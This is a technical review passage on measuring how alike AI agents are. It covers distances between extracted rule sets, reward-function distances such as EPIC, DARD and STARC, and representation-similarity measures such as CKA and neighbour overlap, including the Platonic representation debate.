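Turney's measure is the probability that two models give the same output for a randomly drawn input. He preferred to draw every combination of attributes with equal probability because attributes in real data can be correlated. If two decision trees each use a different attribute from a correlated pair, they will agree on almost all real data, and only test inputs that break the correlation will reveal the difference.

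For an agent, many of those combinations can never occur. For example, in an earlier study, *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (2025), Veronese, Meli and Farinelli of the Verona group extracted rules from an agent as it learned to play Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. On the larger of two maps, the final set contained four rules. One was to move in a direction if there was food within one cell, and another was to do so if there was food within two cells and no wall directly ahead.

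With one of the five random seeds, the learner kept switching between this set and a set without the one-cell rule. Dropping one of the four rules gives a syntactic distance of 0.25. But a cell with food in it can't be a wall, so the two-cell rule already covers every case of the one-cell rule that can arise in a maze. The semantic distance over real game states is therefore 0. It would be above 0 over all combinations of facts, because some of those put a wall and food in the same cell.

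Recorded states are therefore better for studying behaviour in the task, and invented states are better for studying what the rules would imply elsewhere. Sampling error is a smaller concern. Turney shows that an estimate of agreement from n independent draws has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.005 for 10,000 draws. But consecutive steps of an agent's trip are not independent, so recorded states give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent draws.

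### Rules that change when the policy does not

*A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that if several rule sets meet the requirements, ILASP returns one with the lowest cost. So if no vehicle in the records was between 10 and 11 metres away, "within 10" and "within 11" fit the records equally well and are equally long. Two extractions from the same policy could then have a syntactic distance of 1.

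Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, measured how much rules change when only the sample of data changes. The rules predict numbers from tables of data and do not describe policies. In one example, a method called RuleFit learned nine rules from each of five splits of a dataset on galaxies, and no rule appeared in all five sets. In the main experiments, RuleFit's average Jaccard index on this dataset was 0.18, which corresponds to a syntactic distance of 0.82. Another method, SIRUS, which keeps the rules that recur most often across resampled data, had an index of 0.60, so the noise floor of a syntactic distance depends heavily on the rule learner. In the example with nine rules, however, SIRUS explained 74 per cent of the variance in new data, against 85 per cent for RuleFit.

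The Pac-Man learner had 226 possible rules to choose from. Two sets of four rules drawn at random from these have an average Jaccard index of about 0.01, so their average distance is about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. A moderate syntactic distance is therefore good evidence that two rule sets are related, but a distance near 1 is weak evidence that they are unrelated, since the braking rules also have a distance of 1.

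Sometimes rule sets with completely different wording do produce different outputs. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) presents two rule sets, learned from different splits of the COMPAS data, that perform almost identically but share no rule. Both require a condition called the score factor. For a man of 30 who meets it and has five prior offences, one set predicts that he will reoffend and the other doesn't.

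*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) proposes a more lenient measure that compares only the features the rules mention. Both braking rules use only the distance to the vehicle, so their Jaccard index rises from 0 to 1. The COMPAS rule sets share four of five features, which gives an index of 0.8, although they treat the 30-year-old man differently. Because matching whole rule bodies exaggerates small differences in thresholds and matching features hides large ones, only a comparison of outputs can tell small differences from large ones.

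### Activation rate and feature coverage

The *activation rate* of a rule measures how often the rule accounts for what the agent did. The rate is the number of steps at which the agent took a given action and the rule derived it, divided by the number of steps at which the agent took that action. If a car slowed down at 40 of 200 recorded steps, and the rule for slowing down derived that action at 30 of those 40, the rate is 0.75.

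The metric leaves out the other 160 steps, so it doesn't penalise a rule for firing too often. A rule with no conditions, "always slow down", would have an activation rate of 1. The chance level is the share of all states in which the rule fires. If the braking rule fired at 150 of the 200 steps, an activation rate of 0.75 would be no better than chance.

For a whole rule set, the paper defines the rate as a sum over the actions or over the individual rules. With four actions, the sum over actions can reach 4. The sum over rules can be higher, because it counts a step twice if two rules for the same action fire at that step.

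*Feature coverage* is the share of conditions in a rule set that use a given feature. The ten printed warehouse rules contain 24 conditions, excluding numerical comparisons. Ten concern what the robot is carrying (a coverage of 0.42), eight concern requested shelves (0.33), three concern delivery points (0.13) and three concern other robots (0.13). A rule that never fires counts as much as one that fires at every step, so coverage measures how prominent a feature is in the text of the rules, not how much the agent relies on it.

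The researchers also scrambled one kind of fact at a time, such as what the robot was carrying, and recomputed the activation rate. The rate fell most for facts about the robot's load and about requested shelves, and least for facts about other robots. They suggest that the vocabulary could omit facts about other robots. But the scrambling shows only which facts the rules depend on, and finding out what the network depends on requires intervening on it, as Gross and Spieker did when they cut connections in the taxi agent.

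### A driving agent during training

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to cross a junction among other vehicles. At each step it could slow down, speed up or hold its speed. It lost 5 points for a collision and gained 1 for reaching its destination, plus a reward for keeping up a high speed. (The paper's text describes the agent as a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action, but the captions to the results describe a simpler agent that uses a table.)

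The researchers extracted a rule set from each batch of 100 episodes and measured two distances between it and the final rule set. Both distances declined slowly over training, and the semantic distance was steadier. They conclude that the wording of the rules kept changing after the decisions they describe had mostly settled. This is plausible, and the Pac-Man agent shows how it can happen. The decline is less informative, because the last comparison is of the final rule set with itself and must give 0.

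Activation rates were high for slowing down and speeding up, but lower for holding speed, which the car did in many different situations. Coverage was highest for the distance to other vehicles and for whether they were crossing the junction. The terms for vehicles in the same lane or directly in front were hardly used.

The vocabulary limits which differences a comparison of rules can detect. The car's network received the speed of every vehicle, but the researchers built all the rule terms from positions. If one car brakes for fast traffic and another ignores speed, no rule in this vocabulary can express the difference.

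### Two robots in a warehouse

In the second experiment, two robots worked together in a warehouse of 11 by 10 cells with 32 shelves, two of which were requested at any time. Each robot could move forward, turn left or right, or load and unload shelves, and it saw only the 7-by-7 square of cells around it. The reward was 1 for each requested shelf delivered. The researchers trained the robots for 30 million steps on each of 10 random seeds, using MAPPO, a method for training several agents at once, and compared the two robots' rules at different points during training.

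The semantic distance between the two robots fell over training for every action except turning right. The average syntactic distance hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to differences in the specific terms in the rules, which make the rule sets look less alike than they are.

The ten printed rules support that view. Distances in this vocabulary run from 0 to 3 cells, so conditions such as "at least 0 cells away" and "at most 3 cells away" are always true. Four of the rules contain such a condition. Removing it would not change when the rule fires, but the versions with and without it would count as different bodies.

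The fall in semantic distance is evidence about the robots themselves only to the extent that the rules describe them well. The activation rate of the full rule sets rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. If the final rate is an average, the rules failed to derive the robot's action about 70 per cent of the time. If it is the sum over four actions in the paper's definition, the average per action is below 8 per cent.

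A rate this low is also hard to reconcile with the stated aim of fitting every example. Either ILASP left many examples unexplained, or the researchers measured the rate on records ILASP had not learned from. A perfect fit may have been impossible anyway. No rule has an action among its conditions, so the same facts always lead to the same derived actions. If a robot acts differently in two states that have the same description in the vocabulary, the rules cannot fit both.

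Jaccard distances obey the triangle inequality, provided that two empty sets count as identical. Over the same states, the distance between two policies therefore differs from the distance between their rule sets by at most e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the distances from each policy to its own rules. If each rule set derives exactly the robot's action in 99 per cent of states, this bound is 0.02. With an average activation rate of 30 per cent, each e is at least about 0.7, so the bound is at least about 1.4 and gives no constraint, because no distance exceeds 1. The robots' policies may therefore not have become more alike, even though their rules did.

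The rules for loading are the most credible. Their activation rate rose markedly during training, while the rates for the three movements stayed almost constant. The rate for loading also remained fairly high when the researchers tested the same rules on records from larger and harder warehouses. The researchers attribute the low rates for movement to the robot's ability to replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns.

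Another possible explanation is that the vocabulary has no term for the direction the robot is facing. If "north" means north on the map, the rules cannot express whether going forward would take the robot towards a shelf or away from it. That alone could keep the rates for movement low.

### Teammates and an opponent

The third experiment used a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two teammates know which one it is and try to stay close to it while keeping away an adversary that does not know. All three can move up, down, left or right. The results are averages over 5 seeds.

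The semantic distance between a teammate and the adversary was very high, as the researchers expected of players with opposite goals. The distance between the two teammates was nearly as high. The researchers think the teammates probably developed complementary strategies, such as each covering a different landmark.

The rules of the game make this likely. According to the Farama Foundation's game documentation, *Simple Adversary*, the teammates' reward depends on how close the nearer of them is to the target. They therefore have to split up and cover both landmarks to deceive the adversary. If one teammate heads for the target and the other for the decoy, they will move differently when they see the same thing.

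The comparison with the adversary is harder to interpret because the same term can mean different things in different players' rules. In a teammate's rules, "landmark 0" is the target, but in the adversary's it is just one of two landmarks. Similarly, "agent 0" is the adversary in a teammate's rules and a teammate in the adversary's. Applying both rule sets to the same facts therefore does not put the players in the same situation, and part of the distance may come from the naming.

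Chance could also account for much of both results. If each of two rule sets derived one of the four moves at random, they would match in a quarter of states, and their average distance would be 0.75. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down also fell to zero. The two landmarks were often almost level, so the adversary rarely moved vertically, and the rules for those moves no longer matched anything it did.

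The distances kept changing after the players' returns had levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that the policies were still being refined, but it could equally be noise from the rule learner. The paper reports no noise floor to distinguish the two.

### Distances between training runs

The robots and the players in each pair trained together in the same environment, so one robot's behaviour was part of the other's surroundings. A low distance between their rules can result from coordination, and a high one from a division of labour. Neither shows whether two agents trained separately would end up with the same rules.

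The researchers computed averages and confidence intervals over the 10 warehouse seeds and the 5 seeds of the adversary game. The appendix lists all the distances between agents, along with the activation rates and feature coverages, but no distances between seeds.

Such a comparison would need no new training. The 10 warehouse runs provide 45 pairs for each robot, and the existing formulas apply to them. The comparison would have to allow for swapped roles, because the first robot in one run may do the job of the second robot in another. One solution is to match the two robots in one run to the two in the other both ways, and keep the matching with the smaller total distance. The chance level would have to be calculated the same way, because choosing the better of two matchings lowers the distance even between unrelated rule sets.

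## Distances between reward functions inferred from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* explains an agent by its goal. It looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early argument for this approach, that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than the policy does. In the taxi problem, for example, the choices in 500 states follow from three numbers and the layout of the grid.

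Researchers built the existing distances between reward functions to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. Developers need this when they cannot write down what they want and instead learn a reward from human demonstrations or preferences. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents three of the distances as evaluation tools that are particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards. Comparing two explanations of an agent is a new use for these distances, and there is usually no true reward to check against.

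### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, so it chooses better actions more often but never rules any out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out the classic result that such behaviour determines the reward only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state that shifts the rewards without changing the agent's choices.

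The ambiguity is greater for an agent that always takes a best action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an agent's policy fits every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. If an observer sees only the states the agent visits, the rewards in other states could have almost any value, as long as they don't make a different route better for the agent.

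A reward can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without explaining it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward that produces the policy. If the taxi drives south with probability 0.9, this reward assigns log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 to driving south, which only restates the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that some reward fits any policy that gives every action a chance, even if the agent does not choose in the assumed way. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues the inferred goal.

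### Scaling and potential shaping

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because doubling the rewards produces a large difference without changing how policies are ranked. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, the difference can also be small in every state for two functions that rank all policies in opposite orders, such as 0.01R and −0.01R.

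*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is the potential. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. Over a trip, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. Over an infinite trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a bounded potential, and that individual steps around a loop can still have positive shaping rewards.

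Suppose a taxi moves between two squares, a depot and a station, and at each step either stays or drives to the other square. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5. The reward function R gives a reward of 4 for each drive from the depot to the station. A second reward function, R′, is 2R plus potential-based shaping, where the potential is 0 at the depot and −10 at the station.

| Move | R | Shaping | R′ | Canonical R | Canonical R′ |
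|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Depot to station | 4 | −5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Station to depot | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay at station | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The best policy under both R and R′ is to shuttle back and forth, even though R′ gives its largest reward for leaving the station and its correlation with R over the four moves is −0.24. The shaping adds 0 to every policy's return from the depot and 10 to every policy's return from the station.

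### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes first the shaping and then the scale. The first step replaces each reward function with its *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. To see why shaping disappears, let m be the average potential. Shaping changes the four terms by these amounts:

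- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γm
- γm − γ²m

They add up to zero. In the example, with all states and moves equally likely, R averages 2 from the depot, 0 from the station and 1 overall. The canonical reward for driving to the station is therefore 4 + 0 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The same calculation for R′ gives 3 + 3.75 − 1.5 − 2.25 = 3.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, which serves as the chance level. Canonical R′ is twice canonical R, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Without the first step, the distance would have been 0.79, above the chance level.

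Two rewards can produce the same behaviour even when the EPIC distance between them is positive. If the taxi earned 4 for every drive in either direction, it would also shuttle, but this reward's distance from R is 0.23. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid, with two rewards called Path and Cliff. The distance between these rewards is 0.27, although their best policies are the same when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, only Cliff makes it detour away from a costly square.

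EPIC has detected a real difference between the goals, which could matter in another environment. But this complicates comparing explanations, because behaviour on the original grid supports Path and Cliff equally. An inference method could therefore return Path for one agent and Cliff for an identical one.

### What EPIC guarantees, and the choice of transitions

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on *regret*, the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. With finitely many states and actions, the regret under reward A of using the best policy for reward B is at most

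16K × ‖A‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖A‖ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of A's rewards. The coverage distribution must include every transition that either best policy makes, and K is how many times more often a policy may make a transition at a given step than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds even in an environment with different dynamics, provided that the coverage is still adequate.

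The bound can be very loose in practice. The taxi has 500 states and six actions, so if coverage is uniform over the 3,000 state-action pairs, K = 3,000 is always enough. The bound is then 48,000 times the typical reward times the distance, before the discount term, so it is informative only when the distance is tiny.

The measured distance can also miss a large difference between rewards when the transitions used to compute it leave out part of the state space. In a maze where a point has to get around a wall to a goal, the researchers designed a reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy and 0.017 on transitions from random actions, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared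 with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. A researcher who compares inferred goals only on an agent's own recorded trips is using the equivalent of the expert's transitions, on which Mirage was almost indistinguishable from the true reward.

The same experiment shows that an inferred reward can fit behaviour and still be wrong. Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together, produced policies with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on the inferred rewards had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. EPIC did detect the problem: it put the inferred rewards at distances of 0.40 to 0.93 from the true reward, depending on the version and the coverage.

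### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form evaluates the reward on randomly paired states, which can include impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across the room. A hand-written reward specifies a value for these transitions, but a learned reward was not trained on them, so its output may be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random pairs with states that the environment can reach. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw S′ from the states that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′:

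C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The second step is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, but those states are close together.

One test used an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. The researchers took a shaped version of the true reward and replaced its values for impossible transitions with random noise. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.60 to 0.64, near the chance level, while its DARD distance was 0. A reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.69 and a DARD distance of 0.03 on transitions from random actions. Policies trained on this learned reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, so DARD's small distance was the accurate one.

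The evidence from a simulated robot arm is more mixed. Policies trained on a reward learned by regression had a return of 82, against 33 for one learned from preferences. On transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-based reward closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were close despite the large gap in return.

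DARD assumes that the model of the environment is accurate and that the dynamics will stay the same. It is also sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps and is rewarded based on its distance to a target. Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret.

### STARC and a wider notion of equivalence

Once the environment is fixed, some reward changes besides potential shaping and scaling are harmless. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 for one outcome and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for both. Changing the reward for an impossible transition has no effect. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignores these changes too.

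Its simplest canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state that the environment draws, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The method divides each result by its overall size and then measures the distance between the two. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

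Skalse and colleagues constructed a simple case in which DARD fails this test. The agent cycles through three states whatever it does, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. Every policy is equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

STARC also has stronger guarantees. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward R₁. If R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

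J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. This covers all pairs of policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only the best ones. A matching theorem provides a lower bound: some pair of policies always has a regret of at least another constant times the same quantities. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and one fixed environment.

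In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be much less accurate. On the simulated arm, where the STARC distance runs from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for a reward and its shaped version, and 1.71 instead of 2 for a reward and its opposite. The estimates were still in the correct order, but an estimate of 0.9 between two inferred goals would have been no higher than the estimate for two equivalent rewards.

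Whether STARC is suitable for comparing explanations depends on the agent. For agents that choose better actions more often, in the way Kang describes, all the rewards that fit one policy exactly are equivalent under STARC. They need not be equivalent under EPIC, because many inferred rewards depend only on the state and the action, so they cannot include a term for the next state's potential. For agents that always take a best action, two rewards that fit the policy exactly can rank other policies differently and so have a positive STARC distance.

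Equivalence in one environment is also weak evidence of equivalence in another. Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove that an inference method with access only to expected rewards can return a reward function whose expected values are arbitrary wherever the dynamics change. Two inferred reward functions with a STARC distance of 0 on the original map could therefore have different optimal routes after a road closes.

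### When few transitions are possible or sampled

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC leaves some of the shaping in place when transitions are missing from the sample. EPIC's usual estimate divides the sum of the sampled rewards by the number there would be with full coverage, so missing transitions distort the averages. Most transitions can be missing simply because the agent can't make them. A ten-by-ten grid, for example, has 100 states and 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

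They tested this by calculating one canonical reward 1,000 times with different random potentials, which should not change the result. The standard deviation of the results was 0 with every transition sampled, 2.8 with about a third missing, and 7.4 with 77 per cent missing.

Their own distance, SRRD, averages over transitions that tend to occur in the sample and adds four more terms to cancel the remaining shaping. They proved an upper bound on the leftover shaping that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the two rewards are equivalent, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that the samples are missing almost no transitions in which the second state naturally follows the first. These are only upper bounds, so SRRD may not always be the most accurate. The computation it requires grows faster with sample size than EPIC's, although they think STARC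 requires more computation because it has to estimate V.

One of their experiments comes close to comparing explanations. They inferred rewards from separate batches of each agent's behaviour and tested whether a reward's nearest neighbours came from the same agent. Across seven domains and four sources of rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24.

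The advantage was often small for inferred rewards. With rewards inferred by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in the video game StarCraft II, a plain Pearson distance identified the agent in 75.1 per cent of cases, compared with 77.0 for SRRD and 78.1 for DARD. The results show that inferred rewards can help identify which agent produced the behaviour. But the researchers gave the agents different policies, so the experiment does not test whether agents trained alike appear to share a goal.

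### Goals and computations

Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance when the true reward is unknown. They consider larger groups more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, such as that the agent always acts optimally.

Two reward functions at distance 0 can still differ in how easy they are to understand. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) rewrite learned rewards as simpler equivalents before displaying them, and found that the rewritten versions were often much easier to understand. R and R′ for the two-square taxi are equivalent in this sense, but only R makes the goal obvious.

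None of these distances measures how an agent computes its actions. One taxi might plan a route while another looks up each action in a table. If they behave identically, the same inference method applied to the same records will assign them the same reward, just as several circuits can account for one behaviour. Telling the two taxis apart requires comparing their internal activity.

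## Similarity measures for representations, features and circuits

A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activity the input produces inside it, usually at one layer. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how the representations of those inputs relate to one another within each network. Comparing representations neuron by neuron does not work, even for networks trained alike, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

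### Centered kernel alignment

For m inputs, let K be the m-by-m table whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their representations: multiply each neuron's activity for i by its activity for j, and add up the results. Centering the table means subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), in its usual linear form, is the cosine similarity between the centered tables K̄₁ and K̄₂ of two networks:

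CKA = Σ K̄₁K̄₂ / (√ΣK̄₁² × √ΣK̄₂²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ranges from 0 to 1. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or multiplied by a constant. It changes when the representation is stretched in a single direction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such a stretch need not change the output, because a network whose last step is linear can undo the stretch in that step. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1.

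This can happen in practice, at least in simple networks. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several sample sizes. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, no pair reached a CKA of 0.99 at any sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had 4,096 examples.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

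*Neighbour overlap* compares only each input's k nearest neighbours, the inputs whose representations are closest to its own. It is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

Suppose two taxi networks represent each state by a single number. The taxi is empty in states a, b and c and carries a passenger in d, e and f.

| State | a | b | c | d | e | f |
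|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Second network | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

When each network represents a state by a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.999 here because both networks keep the two groups of states far apart. But the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 0, because none of the six states has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. State a, for example, is closest to b in the first network and to c in the second. The measures disagree because CKA depends mostly on the large distances, which neighbour overlap at a small k ignores.

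Conversely, neighbour overlap can be perfect while CKA is low. Suppose one network places 101 inputs along a line, with uneven gaps. Another gives each input a large component that no other input has, plus a much smaller copy of its position on the line. The distances between inputs in the second network are all nearly equal, but their order is the same as in the first. Neighbour overlap is therefore 1 for every k, while CKA is only about 0.1.

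### Chance levels, and inputs that do not match

If two networks' representations of the same m inputs are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has probability k/(m − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other. This is the chance level of neighbour overlap, and it does not depend on the networks' size. For k = 10 and m = 1,024, it is 0.0098.

The chance level of CKA depends on the networks being compared. Shi and colleagues give it as √(P₁P₂)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and P is the *participation ratio*, the effective number of dimensions in which a representation varies. P is 1 for points on a line and 50 for points that vary equally in 50 directions. In the example with 101 inputs, P is 1 for the first network and nearly 100 for the second, so the chance level is about √100/100 = 0.1. The CKA between these two networks is therefore no higher than chance,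 even though they agree on every neighbour.

CKA also requires that the same row in both tables comes from the same input. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives an example where it does not. ProcGen is a set of video games with computer-generated levels. Keshari compared an agent's representations of 1,024 observations from its training levels with those of 1,024 observations from new levels. In the game FruitBot, the CKA for one network design was 0.144, and only 0.023 after the rows of one table were shuffled. Because the paired rows came from different inputs, the higher value before shuffling is not reliable evidence that the agent represents new levels much as it represents familiar ones, although it looks like it.

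A control with 512 observations ruled that out. When paired observations came from the same time step in their episodes, CKA was 0.259 between training and new levels and 0.251 between two sets of training observations. Shuffling one side of the pairs reduced these to 0.040 and 0.039. The score measured how far into an episode each observation came, and whether the level was new made almost no difference.

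Keshari compared a network with itself, but comparing two agents on their own episodes would carry the same risk. If every taxi trip begins with a search for the passenger and ends with a delivery, two unrelated taxi networks could score above chance because their rows follow the same schedule. Giving both agents the same recorded observations avoids this. The score must still be compared with its chance level. One of Keshari's two network designs scored 3.4 times as high as the other on FruitBot, but only 1.14 times as high relative to chance, because its representation varied in more dimensions.

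### The Platonic hypothesis and its critics

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The main evidence was that neighbour overlap between vision models and language models, measured with k = 10 on 1,024 images and their captions, was higher for more capable language models.

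Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Wider networks tend to have a higher chance level for CKA, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best score from. They shuffled one model's inputs many times and rescaled each score so that typical shuffled scores became 0. Neighbour overlap still increased with model size, but the trends in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. Distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. The researchers instead proposed an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are near which.

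Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine structure. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles available, for both models. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection.

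An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. (The paper puts the ratio at about 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap far above chance does not amount to convergence. This is a sound reply to the strong claim that the models share a common representation, but it does not address the weaker claim that they have something in common.

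*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the relations between inputs from the distances between them, both locally and globally. For the global relations, it uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper concludes that representations converge in both local neighbours and this global structure.

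### Ordering the criteria by strength

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these studies disagree largely because they apply different tests to the same models. They define an *alignment criterion* as a relation between inputs that two models must share, a tolerance for mismatches, and a protocol that fixes details such as the number of inputs and the choice of layers. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. The main relations, from strongest to weakest, are:

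| What must match | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | The convergence that the Platonic hypothesis predicts |
| All distances, up to a common scale | A CKA of exactly 1 |
| The order of all distances, from closest pair to farthest | |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | A neighbour overlap of exactly 1 |

If two models match in one row, they also match in every row below it, but not necessarily in the rows above. The two networks with 101 inputs match in the bottom two rows but not in the top two. Spanning trees don't fit into this sequence. The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but two models can share a spanning tree without sharing neighbours, and vice versa. The criteria therefore form a branching order, which Shi and colleagues call a lattice.

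The guarantee holds only for exact matches. The two taxi networks have a CKA of 0.999 but share no nearest neighbour at k = 1, so a very high CKA does not guarantee any neighbour overlap.

This ordering helps with the first disagreement, because the Platonic hypothesis is a claim at the top of the table based on evidence from the bottom. Scale is the important factor in the results of Koepke and colleagues. With k fixed at 10, a larger collection brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the same formula tests finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed. Since using more inputs does not automatically lower the overlap, the fall shows that vision and language models agree less on fine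 distinctions than on coarse ones, much as Koepke and colleagues concluded.

The overlap between two models' minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it mostly repeats their nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1). A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested, these links made up about 88 per cent of those the two trees shared. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no established trend with model size.

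Two models that put distances in the same order but stretch them differently would agree on neighbours and disagree on CKA, as in the example with 101 inputs. Shi and colleagues looked for such a stretch between real vision and language models. Allowing any order-preserving curve, instead of a straight line, explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the difference between their distances. The models therefore differ in how they order the distances, not just in how they stretch them.

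### Calibrating a maximum over layers

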